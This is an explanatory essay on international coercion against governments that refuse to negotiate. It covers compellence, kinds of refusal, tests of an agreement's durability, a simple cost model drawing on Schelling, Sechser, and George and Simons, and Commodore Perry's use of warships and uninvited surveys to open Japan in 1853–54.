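# Whether coercion produces durable agreements when the target refuses to negotiate

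## What coercion, refusal and durability mean

In international politics, coercion is the use of threats to influence what another government does. States often turn to it when the other government refuses to negotiate, which can mean returning letters unopened, turning envoys away, or talking for years without agreeing to anything. States have used warships, embargoes, uninvited surveys and bombing to break that resistance, and sometimes an agreement has followed. The answer to whether such an agreement lasts after the pressure ends depends a good deal on what counts as success.

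A threat can win a meeting, a signature, or decades of compliance, but it often wins one without the others. In 1972 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in the two Linebacker campaigns. Hanoi halted its offensive against the South and accepted a cease-fire, and the political scientist Robert Pape counts the bombing as a coercive success. But Patrick Bratton (2005) argues in *When Is Coercion Successful?* that the bombing at best bought time, because the North took Saigon in 1975. Scholars also disagree about the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Alexander George and William Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, treat it as a failure because Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and a war followed. Pape counts it as a success because Iraq left Kuwait without the coalition having to conquer Iraq.

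Coercion can also succeed at first and then fail. China fired missiles and held exercises near Taiwan in 1995–96, and for a while it seemed to get what it wanted. President Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, and Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, scaled back his diplomacy abroad. Lee soon resumed it, as Bratton recounts, and defence cooperation between Washington and Taipei, which had been declining, revived. Another difficulty is that coercers want both to get the largest concession they can and to avoid a war. Todd Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that these aims conflict, because larger demands carry a greater risk of fighting. A government that settles peacefully for a small concession has avoided war but given up some of what it wanted.

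### Deterrence, compellence, coercive diplomacy and brute force

Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country has a dam that can cut the flow, and it sends most of its exports through a port in the downstream country.

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep another party from starting an action. While the gates are open, the downstream government announces that it will shut the port if they ever close. It can then wait indefinitely, because it has to act only if the upstream government closes them. If the gates stay open, nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason, and the upstream government can say that it never meant to close them.

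Suppose the gates have closed. Compellence is the use of a threat to make another party change what it is doing or give something up. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) because English had no good counterpart to "deterrence", and he held that the two differ in timing and initiative. The downstream government must now move first, and often it can make the threat believable only by starting to carry it out, which here means shutting the port until the gates open. It must set a deadline that gives the other side enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. It must also specify how much it wants. "Keep the gates open" is clear enough, but "open them" leaves unclear how far, for how long, and whether the same will hold next summer.

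With every such threat, the coercer must also assure the target that compliance will end the pressure and won't invite new demands. In Schelling's example, a man who orders another to move back a mile must also convince him that no demand for a second mile will follow. Under a deterrent threat, the target can see each day that the coercer leaves it alone while it holds still, but under a compellent threat it must trust the coercer before it acts. The upstream government might open the gates and find that the port stays shut until it also hands over free electricity. This is a commitment problem, in which one party doesn't believe another's promise because the other will later gain by breaking it. The coercer has the same problem, since the upstream government may promise to keep the river open and then close it in the next drought.

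Coercive diplomacy is compellence by threats or limited force that leaves the target to choose whether to comply. The downstream government might set a deadline, shut the port, send a patrol boat to the border and offer to buy power from the dam. Any force it uses is "exemplary" in George's sense, just enough to show resolve and a readiness to do more. George himself used "coercive diplomacy" more narrowly, only for defensive demands, which tell an opponent to stop or undo something. He called threats that make a victim give up something of value "blackmail". A demand to reopen the gates would be coercive diplomacy by his definition, and a demand for the dam would be blackmail. He disliked "compellence" partly because it covers both, and partly because it suggests that threats alone produce compliance, when persuasion and concessions may matter as much.

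His boundary is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what the normal state of affairs is, and it excludes most demands for access. When Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships to Japan in 1853, he wanted relations that Japan had long declined, and Japan had made no recent move for him to undo. Only the broader sense of coercive diplomacy fits such cases.

Brute force means taking the thing demanded, so the taker does not need the target's consent. In a water dispute, the downstream state's soldiers could cross the border, seize the dam and open the gates. But Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that force alone can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. Unless the soldiers stay, they cannot make the upstream engineers release water every spring, report the snowmelt or repair the turbines, which is most of what a water agreement involves. Schelling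 also warned that brute force and coercion often differ in purpose rather than in the weapon used. The same raid on a village can clear people out of the way or frighten their neighbours into obedience. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that to military officers "coercion" has overtones of blackmail, and that they like "brute force" no better.

Some acts that change a situation without the other side's consent fall between a threat and a seizure. A fait accompli is a change that the other side must accept or reverse, such as a canal dug overnight across disputed ground. A unilateral survey measures, maps or observes another party's territory or facilities without its permission, as when the downstream side's aircraft photograph the reservoir to learn how full it is. States with satellites can do this from orbit, and arms-control diplomats call a state's own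 remote tools for checking whether others keep an agreement "national technical means". A survey may also create a claim. Schelling described how an intruder who flies over a border can plead an accident if anyone objects and, if nobody does, continue until the flights seem like a right.

### Five kinds of refusal

A refusal to negotiate can mean several things, because a government is made up of officials with different powers. Bratton stresses that a coercer has to learn who on the other side must do what for the pressure to work. The officials who can receive an envoy usually cannot ratify a treaty or keep a dam open for thirty years.

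The earliest form of refusal is refusal of contact, in which the upstream government returns the coercer's letters and stops its envoy at the frontier. At this point the coercer wants something small and quick, so a short, visible show of strength may be enough. Schelling observed that verbal compliance will do when symbolic submission is itself the aim, and accepting a letter is close to that. The gain is equally small, because the upstream government has admitted the envoy but kept the gates shut.

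Turning up is less likely to overcome a refusal of discussion, because the coercer has already turned up. The upstream government receives the envoy politely but will not talk about water. It may send an official who lacks "full powers", which the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as the document designating a person to represent the state in negotiating or adopting a treaty text. Pressure has to make the target worse off for staying silent, and slow pressure often suits this because there is no single moment at which the target feels obliged to fight. In June 1945 French troops held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Argument failed to move them. President Truman then told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew,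 and by Schelling's account this worked. The French depended completely on those supplies, and few targets depend so heavily on the coercer.

In a refusal of signature, the target has negotiated but rejects the text. The size of the demand matters most at this stage. George and Simons argue that larger demands stiffen resistance, and that an offer attached to the threat can achieve what the threat alone cannot. The classic instrument is the ultimatum, which combines a specific demand with a time limit and a threat of punishment. It can backfire badly, as it did in 1941 when the United States cut off Japan's oil while demanding that Japan leave China. Japan's leaders saw no acceptable way out and chose war. A target can also blunt an ultimatum by accepting part of it. Before the Gulf War, American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would weaken the pressure on him by announcing a partial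 withdrawal from Kuwait.

A state can refuse to ratify a treaty its envoy has signed because signing and consenting can be separate acts. Under the Vienna Convention, ratification is an act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. An envoy can therefore sign under threat from a fleet, and his government can still decline. The threat may not frighten a legislature or a court faction that never saw the fleet, and threatening the envoy harder doesn't help. In modern law, it can also void the consent it was meant to secure. Article 51 of the Convention, whose wording the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) reproduces, denies any legal effect to consent procured by coercing a state's representative personally. Ratification is also politically difficult because obeying a compellent threat looks much more like submission than holding still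 under a deterrent one, and politicians who vote for the treaty put their names to it. Schelling thought that vague or private demands were sometimes easier to meet for this reason. Quieter pressure therefore suits ratification better, especially if the treaty contains something its supporters can defend at home.

Refusal of performance comes after the parties have signed and ratified an agreement. In the river example, the target opens the gates for one season, or only halfway, and then closes them. One reason to expect this, according to Bratton, is that some officials have staked their careers on the old policy and will try to restore it. A threat that ends when the agreement is signed does not deter them. Schelling concluded that when compliance takes time, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee, a hostage, or a threat that it can repeat. British airmen who bombed the villages of Arab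 tribes between the world wars demanded a fine and hostages, apparently in part so that they could enforce the terms later without bombing again. George and Simons add precise terms and agreed procedures for verifying compliance. On the river, a gauge that both sides can read may do more to keep the gates open than the patrol boat. Precise terms and agreed procedures also protect the target, because a vague settlement leaves the coercer room to make further demands.

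### Tests of durability

A durable agreement is one that the parties still observe after the original threat has receded, and that they change only by consent. Compilers of conflict data use the term "imposed settlement" for terms that one side forces on the other at the end of a dispute. The label describes only how the settlement began, so an imposed settlement may be durable or may collapse within a year.

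The simplest measure of an agreement's durability is the number of years it stays in force. By that measure, the Vietnamese cease-fire of 1973 was not durable, and many results of lesser pressure probably weren't either. Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's *Force without War* (1978) examined 215 American shows of force after the Second World War. Bratton reports research on American uses of force between 1946 and 1975, which found that they mostly gained time and that their effect declined sharply as time passed. But the number of years is a crude measure on its own, because a treaty can remain formally in force while everyone ignores it.

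A stricter test of durability is whether the target keeps the agreement without a new threat. If the downstream government has to close the port every April to get the gates opened, it is repeating the coercion and hardly has an agreement. The relevant evidence is how the target behaved when the coercer was weak, distracted or far away.

Long-lived agreements usually change, so it also matters whether they change by consent or by breach. If one side stops honouring a water quota, that counts against durability, but renegotiating the quota counts in its favour. The law has complicated this test for recent treaties. Legal doctrine before the First World War accepted treaties that a victor had imposed, but Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, again in AALCO's text, voids any treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter. This gives a coerced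 government an argument for abandoning the treaty without admitting a breach. The Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 52 does not mention trade or finance, which the conference that drafted the Convention addressed separately in the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. The declaration condemns such coercion but does not invalidate treaties that result from it.

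The last test is whether the coercer kept its own side of the agreement. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States offered not to invade the island and to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The United States did remove those missiles. If it had not, a later Soviet breach would have been little evidence about whether coerced agreements last, because the United States would have broken the agreement first.

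A treaty can last a long time and still rest on force. Schelling argued that violence can shape an outcome even when none occurs, because the most successful threats never have to be carried out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged, yet violence made the Danes submit. Hungary fell into Moscow's power through a military victory about ten years before Soviet troops crushed the 1956 rising in Budapest, and an observer in 1955 might have mistaken the quiet for acceptance. American forces captured Mexico City in 1847 and traded it for everything they wanted from the war, and most of the border drawn by the next year's peace treaty still stands. Mexico may have come to accept that border, or may only have judged that it could not change it. The treaty's age is consistent with both explanations, and only the other tests can begin to distinguish them.

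### Hearing, signature and observance

The evidence on coercion covers three stages: hearing, signature and observance. The target grants a hearing when it meets the coercer and discusses the demand, which ends its refusal of contact and discussion. Signature runs from an agreed text through ratification. Observance covers everything after ratification, and it is the only stage to which the tests of durability apply.

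Pressure that works at one stage can do harm at the next. Schelling saw that bombing North Vietnam might strengthen Hanoi's wish to comply but also made complying harder, because any step would look like surrender. A fleet in the harbour may get an envoy received within a week, but the officials who receive him then have to face their rivals at home and get the treaty past them.

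## When a threat moves a government that refuses to talk

A government under threat has to compare what it would lose by giving way with what it would lose by holding out. Most explanations of why coercion works or fails concern one part of that comparison. The small model below shows how the parts affect one another. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe how any real government behaves, because nobody can measure a loss such as humiliation.

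### The target's choice

Suppose a coercer sends a fleet to demand the use of a port. If the target complies, it loses the port, worth V, and suffers humiliation h. The coercer may also return with further demands, with probability r, and the target would then lose a further F. If the target refuses, it loses nothing unless the coercer carries out the threat, which happens with probability q. The target would then suffer damage D and still lose the port with probability w.

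Cost of complying = V + h + rF

Cost of refusing = q(D + wV)

Let V be 20, h 10, F 60, D 80 and w 0.5. If q is 0.5, the target's expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × (80 + 10) = 45. If the target puts the risk of further demands at 0.5, its expected loss from complying is 20 + 10 + 30 = 60, so it refuses. If it puts that risk at 0.2, its expected loss from complying is 42, so it complies. The fleet is the same in both cases, and only the target's estimate of the risk of further demands differs.

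If the coercer sends a larger fleet, q rises to 0.7 and the target's loss from refusing rises to 63. If r stayed at 0.5, the loss from complying would still be 60, and the target would comply. But a larger fleet can also take more next year. If the target therefore puts r at 0.8, its loss from complying rises to 78 and it still refuses. The difference is 15, the same as with the smaller fleet, so the extra ships have gained the coercer nothing.

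The size of a demand matters so much in the model because each extra unit of V adds a full unit to the cost of complying but only q times w, or 0.25 in the first example, to the cost of refusing. If the coercer wants lasting cooperation, which it cannot seize by force, w is zero. Refusing then costs only 40, so the target that would otherwise have complied at a cost of 42 refuses.

### Goliath's Curse

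In *Goliath's Curse*, Todd Sechser (2010) asked why states that threaten much weaker opponents so often fail. He argues that a government that appeases an aggressor loses reputation as well as whatever it concedes. A challenger that recognises this loss can offset it with a side payment or a smaller demand, and the target will then comply. Strong challengers, however, are more likely to underestimate the loss and so offer too little. In the example above, a coercer that overlooks rF thinks the target loses only 30 by complying, so it cannot understand why a threat worth 45 has failed.

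Sechser later added a second explanation, which concerns what the coercer asks for. In his formal model the coercer doesn't know whether the target is "tough", meaning that war would cost it relatively little, or "weak". It can make a modest demand that either kind would accept, or a large one that only a weak target would accept. It gambles on the large demand when the chance of facing a tough target is below a threshold:

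(weak target's war cost − tough target's war cost) ÷ (weak target's war cost + coercer's war cost)

Suppose the disputed thing is worth 1, and war would cost a weak target 0.3, a tough target 0.1 and the coercer 0.2. The threshold is then 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 percent. If the coercer becomes stronger, so that war would cost a weak target 0.45, a tough target 0.15 and the coercer only 0.1, the threshold rises to about 55 percent. The coercer will now gamble against worse odds, and on Sechser's assumptions the chance that its threat fails rises from 8 to about 15 percent. If a second crisis is possible, even a weak target will reject some demands that it would otherwise accept, because the coercer may then take it for a tough one and ask for less next time.

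Data on compellent threats show that powerful states often fail. In Sechser's model, stronger coercers fail more often because they attempt more, but they still gain more on average. His argument therefore does not depend on military weakness being an asset, an idea that a writer at the political-science blog Duck of Minerva finds implausible.

His main case is the Soviet pressure on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack through Finnish territory. According to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021), he met in person with a Finnish delegation at the Kremlin on 12 October and demanded that Finland move its border on the Karelian Isthmus, the neck of land near Leningrad, to 20 miles east of Viipuri and destroy all its fortifications there. He also wanted a naval base at Hankö, anchorage rights and islands in the Gulf of Finland. Stalin and his foreign minister,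 Molotov, fully expected the Finns to accept.

The Finns negotiated but refused to sign. They made counteroffers, and Stalin moderated his demands at several points, but he stayed close to his original position because he believed that Finland would not dare to resist. The demand that Finland give up its fortifications on the isthmus was especially hard to combine with any assurance against further demands. Without them, Finland would have been less able to refuse such demands, so complying would itself have raised r.

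The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. The war lasted more than three months and killed an estimated 127,000 Soviets, according to Sechser. Finland ultimately ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded. The historian Kimmo Rentola, in Unseen Histories' *Why did Joseph Stalin decide to invade Finland in 1939?*, regards the war as a strategic blunder for Stalin, and Sechser thinks both sides overplayed their hands. The case fits Goliath's Curse but does not prove it. Finnish leaders also hoped that Germany would restrain Moscow, so they may have refused partly because they thought q was low.

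In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats fail because drones, contractors, a volunteer army and borrowed money have made it so easy for the United States to use force that threatening it no longer shows serious intent. Sechser questions this in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, asking why an adversary would doubt that Washington would use force if doing so were really that easy. Chamberlain finds that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, but she has only 19 cases. Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes, and without them that era's figure falls to 27 percent. He thinks adversaries read American signals accurately, expecting bombing but seeing that Washington does not want to fight a long ground war.

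### Assurance

If the target mainly fears further demands, the coercer has to make its promise of restraint believable. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that scholars have studied threats closely but neglected these assurances. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a state that would win a later war has little reason to stop at its current demand. Sechser holds that a weak state resists in order to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue instead that it expects later demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what is in dispute while it can.

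A strong state can compensate with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and not exploiting those who complied. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then bound Germany by a series of treaties. They credit this with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for several decades.

They tested the theory in March 2018 with a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. The researchers varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region,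 and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then advised on how to answer the demand and judged how likely China was to put pressure on American forces after a refusal and after a concession.

Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.40 on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in the assurance by about 0.18. The record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34, barely changed belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

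Chinese superiority also reduced resistance on balance, which counts against any simple claim that more power makes threats less effective. In the model, the rise in q outweighed the rise in r. Cebul and colleagues note that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more believable. More ships can add little to q when the target already expects an attack, but they may still raise r. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and the effects were small. China's record with Vietnam by itself accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in their willingness to resist.

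Evidence from actual crises supports this. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used data on more than 200 threats and found that governments gave in more readily when they did not expect further challenges. But in the model of *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, assurances matter only where war would result without them, while threats are widely useful. Assurance is also hard to combine with a threat, because the coercer has to reassure the target while threatening it with force. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, treats the two as distinct kinds of signalling, and describes reassurance as states trying to show that their goals are compatible.

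### Severe demands, inducements and deadlines

Assurance helps little when the demand would destroy the people who have to accept it. In the introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Phil Haun observes that coercion should in theory always succeed, since the United States should try it only when it expects the target to give in. He argues that in practice policymakers match threats to demands badly, and that some demands are too severe for the target to accept. Sechser summarises Haun's examples as demands for regime change and for valuable homeland territory.

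The model gives the same result. If V rises to 100, the target trusts the coercer completely (r is zero), and q is 0.7, the target loses 110 by complying and expects to lose 0.7 × (80 + 50), or 91, by refusing. George and Simons describe such a mismatch in the Reagan administration's pressure on Nicaragua, where the American terms threatened the Sandinista government more than the punishment did. A coercer can also make a limited demand this threatening by leaving its intentions unclear. In 2002–03, American officials would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons.

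An inducement reduces the target's loss from complying, whereas a threat increases its loss from refusing. With the first fleet, at r = 0.5, the target would lose 15 more by complying than by refusing. The second fleet failed to close that gap, but any offer worth more than 15 to the target would have closed it. President Kennedy made substantial offers in both cases that George and Simons count as clear successes, Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962.

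The order of threat and offer seems to matter too. In Laos, Kennedy signalled early that he would accept a neutral country. The Communist governments rejected the American proposal, and the local Communist forces began a new offensive. The talks progressed only after he added threats of intervention. In Cuba, he put off discussing concessions until he had shown he was ready to fight. An offer can also add to the humiliation. George and Simons suspect that Hanoi saw President Johnson's public offer of 1965 as a bribe to abandon its allies in the South.

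Coercers set deadlines to make their threats more credible, since a government that lets its own deadline pass without acting looks weak. They often move troops for the same reason, although Post and Sechser note in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* that scholars disagree about why this works. Some think visible preparations make it politically damaging to back down, while others think they shift the balance of forces. An ultimatum can lead to war or partial compliance, and George and Simons warn that the target may also take it for a bluff or find acceptance too humiliating.

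A public deadline can prevent a settlement by making compliance more humiliating. Take the target that complied because it would lose 42 by complying and 45 by refusing. Suppose a public deadline raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raises h from 10 to 25. The target would now lose 57 by complying and 54 by refusing, so it refuses a settlement it would have accepted without the deadline. A coercer can instead announce that it will raise the pressure step by step, which George and Simons call the "gradual turning of the screw". This approach gives up the sense of urgency but avoids some of the danger.

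### Why a government may refuse even to talk

Some governments refuse any contact or discussion, although a meeting in itself does them almost no harm. The model helps explain why if the demand is only a hearing, with V at 2 and h at 5. Everyone knows that the real demand will follow, so r may be 0.9. With F at 60, the target loses 61 by meeting. It loses 0.5 × (80 + 1), or about 40, by refusing, so it turns the envoy away. If the target believes that it can listen and still say no, F might fall to 20. It then loses only 25 by meeting, so it receives the envoy.

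A government may stay silent because talking about terms concedes that the matter is negotiable. Robert Trager, in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, shows formally that offering a compromise leads an adversary to think the state would concede more, although states make such offers anyway. The Finns faced this problem in 1939, when Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" According to Sechser, the Finns realised that the question was meant to find out how far they would go, and they refused to cooperate. A threat can bring such a government to talks, but it cannot easily make it bargain. The coercer may do better by agreeing that talks will not prejudice either side's claim.

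Other governments are concerned about their reputation. Treisman (2004) sets out the common view that giving in to one challenger weakens a state's reputation with the rest, and that the danger is greatest when there are many challengers. A stronger threat can outweigh this damage without removing it, but a smaller demand can avoid it. In Sechser's model, challengers learn nothing about a government when it accepts a demand so modest that even a tough government would accept it.

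Leaders may also refuse because talking would lose them support at home. George and Simons think Saddam Hussein probably rejected the 1990–91 ultimatum partly because he regarded acceptance as humiliating and politically damaging. A public threat increases that risk. It can succeed only if the leaders' key supporters fear the punishment more than they resent the surrender. A face-saving concession often works better.

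Threats are most useful against a government that is stalling because it expects the threat to weaken over time. Saddam believed that Arab politics would break up the coalition against him, and the Finns hoped for help from Germany. A coercer can make delay harmful to the target by imposing an immediate embargo or setting a deadline, provided that the target has an acceptable way to get the embargo lifted or meet the deadline.

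### Conditions for success

George and Simons compared seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy between 1941 and 1991 and identified eight conditions that favour success. Most of these conditions correspond to something in the model.

| Condition | Place in the model |
|---|---|
| A clear objective | Fixes V in the target's mind |
| Strong motivation in the coercer | Raises q |
| The target's belief that the coercer cares more about the issue | Raises q, and usually goes with a smaller V |
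| A sense of urgency | Weakens the hope that q will fall, but may raise h |
| Strong leadership | No direct place |
| Domestic and international support | Raises q |
| The target's fear of escalation | Raises q and D |
| Clear terms of settlement | Lowers r |

They treat none of the eight factors as sufficient. They give most weight to four: the target's belief that the coercer cares more, urgency, fear of escalation and clear terms. All four were present in Laos and Cuba, and none of the other five cases clearly had more than one. Cuba fits the model well. Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles but not of Castro, which kept V low. The build-up of American forces in the southern states and the shooting down of an American U-2 aircraft seem to have convinced Khrushchev that stronger action might be close.

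Urgency fits less well, since the oil embargo of 1941 put Japan under intense time pressure and Japan still did not comply. The model allows the target only to comply or refuse, but Japan attacked and Finland made counteroffers. The reasoning can also become circular, because anyone who knows how a crisis ended can choose values of q and r that produce that result. George warned against a similar habit. He would not accept that a threat had failed because it was not credible enough without evidence of how the target's leaders had made their decision.

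Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock proposed a shorter list of conditions in their 2005 article on Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. They require that the means of pressure be proportionate to the demand, that both sides share an understanding of what each will receive for what it gives, and that the threat be credible. Their second condition gives the coercer's own obligations more prominence than George and Simons do, who cover them mainly under the terms of settlement. It is also the closest of the three to r.

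Jentleson and Whytock also examined whether the target's elites would pass the pressure on to the leader or shield him from it. The model leaves this out because it treats the target as one person making one choice. In 1962 Khrushchev controlled both his diplomats and the captains of the ships carrying missiles to Cuba, so his decision to comply was enough. In 1941, by contrast, Japan's government had only limited control over its commanders in China, whose troops would have had to carry out any withdrawal.

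## Warships and surveys without permission: Japan and Korea, 1853–1882

In the mid-nineteenth century, Japan and Korea refused to make treaties with Western governments. Several navies tried to change this with similar tactics. They anchored warships near the capital, refused to go where local law sent foreigners, and surveyed the channels without permission. Commodore Perry got a treaty from Japan this way in 1854. French and American squadrons fought their way ashore in Korea in 1866 and 1871 but left without treaties. Japan used the same method on Korea in 1875–76 and got one.

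The shogunate, a line of military rulers in Edo (now Tokyo), governed Japan in the name of a secluded emperor. American documents of the time call the shogun "the Emperor". The shogunate allowed only Dutch and Chinese merchants to trade, and only at Nagasaki, far to the southwest. Korea was stricter. Its king sent tribute to the Chinese emperor, and the only other country it dealt with was Japan, through a trading post at Busan.

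### Biddle's visit, 1846

Commodore James Biddle anchored in Edo Bay on 20 July 1846 with the *Columbus* and the *Vincennes*, which together carried about 100 guns. His orders were to find out whether Japan's ports were open, but not in a way that would "excite a hostile feeling". Stephen Luce, a midshipman on the *Columbus*, printed the orders in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Commodore Biddle's Visit to Japan, 1846* (1905). Biddle passed over Nagasaki because officials there could only forward a proposal to Edo, a seven-week journey.

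Armed boats surrounded the ships, and the Japanese let nobody land. A week later an officer brought the answer that Japan would make no treaty and that the Americans must leave and not come back. Biddle replied that the United States wanted a treaty only if Japan did too, and that he would sail the next day if the weather allowed. Japanese boats towed his ships out.

Biddle writes in *Commodore Biddle's Official Account of His Visit to Japan* that when he went to a junk to collect the reply, a Japanese soldier knocked or pushed him back into his own boat. The officers apologised and asked how he wanted the man punished, and Biddle said it should be done according to the laws of Japan.

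Biddle made no threat over the treaty, but he did make one over drinking water. The Japanese brought the ship 180 gallons on the first day and 800 on the second. He said he would send his boats ashore for water if they didn't supply him properly. They warned him this would cause trouble, and he repeated the threat. On the third day they brought more than 11,000 gallons. The demand was small and matched Japan's policy, since the shogunate had ordered its officials in 1842 to give foreign ships fuel and water and send them away.

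Luce believed that Biddle's courtesy had inclined the Japanese to receive later Americans well. But according to Oronato, in *Opening of Japan, 1849-1854*, others in the navy still resented the shove in January 1849, when Commander James Glynn received orders to recover some American seamen held by Japan. If local officials said they had to consult Edo, Glynn was to sail there at once and negotiate in person. He went to Nagasaki in the *Preble* and left with the men that April. Japan Today's *Commodore Perry's black ships deliver a letter to Japan in July 1853* also judges that Biddle had not been forceful enough.

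### Perry at Uraga, July 1853

Matthew Perry arrived off Uraga, at the mouth of Edo Bay, on 8 July 1853 with two steam frigates, the *Susquehanna* and the *Mississippi*, and two sailing sloops. The fullest American account of what followed is the *Narrative of the Expedition of an American Squadron to the China Seas and Japan* (1856), which the clergyman Francis Hawks compiled from the expedition's journals. The account is not neutral, because Perry corrected every word before printing and presented it as his official report.

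Perry had decided to demand as a right what earlier visitors had asked for as a favour. He stayed in his cabin, spoke to local officials only through his subordinates, and said he would meet only a dignitary of the highest rank. When guard boats gathered round the ships, he threatened to disperse them by force, and they left. The vice-governor of Uraga said that Japanese law required Perry to go to Nagasaki. Perry refused and said he expected the Japanese to receive President Fillmore's letter where he was.

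The next morning Kayama Eizaemon, an assistant in the Uraga governor's office, came aboard claiming to be the governor and repeated the point about Nagasaki. The Americans replied that if the government did not appoint a suitable person to take the letter, Perry would go ashore "with a sufficient force" and deliver it himself. Kayama asked for four days to consult Edo and got three. Perry had insisted on dealing with a high-ranking official but had not yet met with one.

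Boats from each ship had been sounding the harbour since daylight. Kayama said Japanese law forbade this. The Americans answered that American law commanded it, and that they were as bound by their laws as he was by his. Perry called this the second important point he had gained, after the removal of the guard boats.

On 11 July Perry sent the survey boats further up the bay with the *Mississippi* behind them. About thirty-five Japanese boats came out to block the way. Lieutenant Silas Bent, who commanded the survey party, told his men to fix bayonets, but the Japanese kept coming. Bent turned aside to avoid a collision and sent for the *Mississippi*. The Japanese boats gave way when the steamer approached. The party went ten to twelve miles beyond the anchorage and found deep water all the way.

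Kayama hurried out to ask what the ship was doing. The Americans told him that Perry would return in the spring with a larger force if he could not finish his business on this visit, and that he wanted an anchorage nearer the capital. Kayama said that Edo would probably accept the letter.

On 12 July the two sides agreed that a high official would receive the letter on shore but would have no power to discuss it. The Japanese wanted to send their answer through the Dutch or Chinese at Nagasaki. Perry refused, but agreed to leave and come back for it after some months. On 14 July he landed with nearly 300 men at Kurihama, a small bay near Uraga, and handed over the letter. In their receipt, the Japanese stated that they had accepted it contrary to their law, and that he should now go.

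Perry had obtained only a hearing, and he had asked for little more on that visit. Fillmore's mild letter requested friendship, trade, coal and provisions, and protection for shipwrecked sailors. He suggested that Japan might suspend its ban on foreign trade for five or ten years as an experiment and restore it if the results disappointed. This offer, if the Japanese believed it, lowered the risk of further demands, but Perry's promise to return in the spring with a larger squadron suggested that more would follow.

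Perry's arrival caused a panic in Edo. SamuraiWiki, drawing on the historian William Steele, describes people fleeing the city, a steep rise in the price of rice, and armourers working to equip the warrior class. Officials were less surprised, since the Dutch had warned them the year before. Earlier, when Perry stopped in the Ryukyu Islands on his way, the lord of Satsuma, whose domain controlled them, wrote that there might be little to worry about because the Americans seemed honest.

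### What the survey added

Biddle's boats had also taken soundings, followed by Japanese boats, but the soundings gained him nothing because he then left when told to. Perry's surveys were useful because he had refused to leave and might need the information.

One gain from the surveys was safer navigation. Japanese charts marked no depths, and the largest junks Perry saw drew no more than eight feet. Perry's journal, *The Japan Expedition, 1852–1854* (1968), identifies a French chart of 1848 as the best foreign chart of those seas, and says that the waters around Edo were almost entirely unknown to foreigners. When the squadron returned in February 1854, the *Macedonian* ran onto a rock ledge missing from its chart, and a steamer had to haul it off.

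Perry also used soundings to work out where his guns would reach. Before the meeting at Kurihama, he had the little bay examined and learned that his ships could lie within gunshot of the reception building. In 1854 he rejected the town of Kanagawa for the talks because the water was too shallow for his ships to get that close. He chose the village of Yokohama instead, where the guns of his line of ships could cover five miles of shore.

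Perry sent the *Mississippi* up the bay "in part for effect", expecting that a powerful ship closer to Edo would alarm the authorities and improve their answer. The city had good reason for alarm, because much of its food and goods came by sea. Hawks's *Narrative* mentions sixty-seven junks passing the American guns on their way up the bay in a single day. The better answer came the same day as the survey, which fits Perry's explanation. But his deadline was about to expire and he had already threatened to land, so nobody can say how much the survey contributed.

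A similar claim about the second visit is weaker. In February 1854 the Japanese spent ten days urging Perry to go back to Uraga, then suddenly offered Yokohama. The *Narrative* connects this offer with the discovery of six fathoms of water within four or five miles of Edo. But it also says the surveyors reported that depth only after Perry had said he would accept Yokohama. The Japanese may have yielded simply because they saw boats and ships coming closer.

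The survey also showed that Japan could not enforce its own ban, or would not risk a war to do so. Officials protested in July 1853, but Perry kept surveying off Kawasaki and Sarushima after the letter was delivered, according to SamuraiWiki, which cites Japanese museum records. In March 1854 an American captain told a Japanese prefect that the surveyors needed to plant signals on shore. The prefect seemed to accept this and asked only that they keep out of the villages. Schelling thought an uninvited flight could become a right in the same way. The Americans' success depended on Japanese restraint and on Bent's decision to turn aside. A shot from either side on 11 July could have ended the visit very differently, as a survey in Korea later showed.

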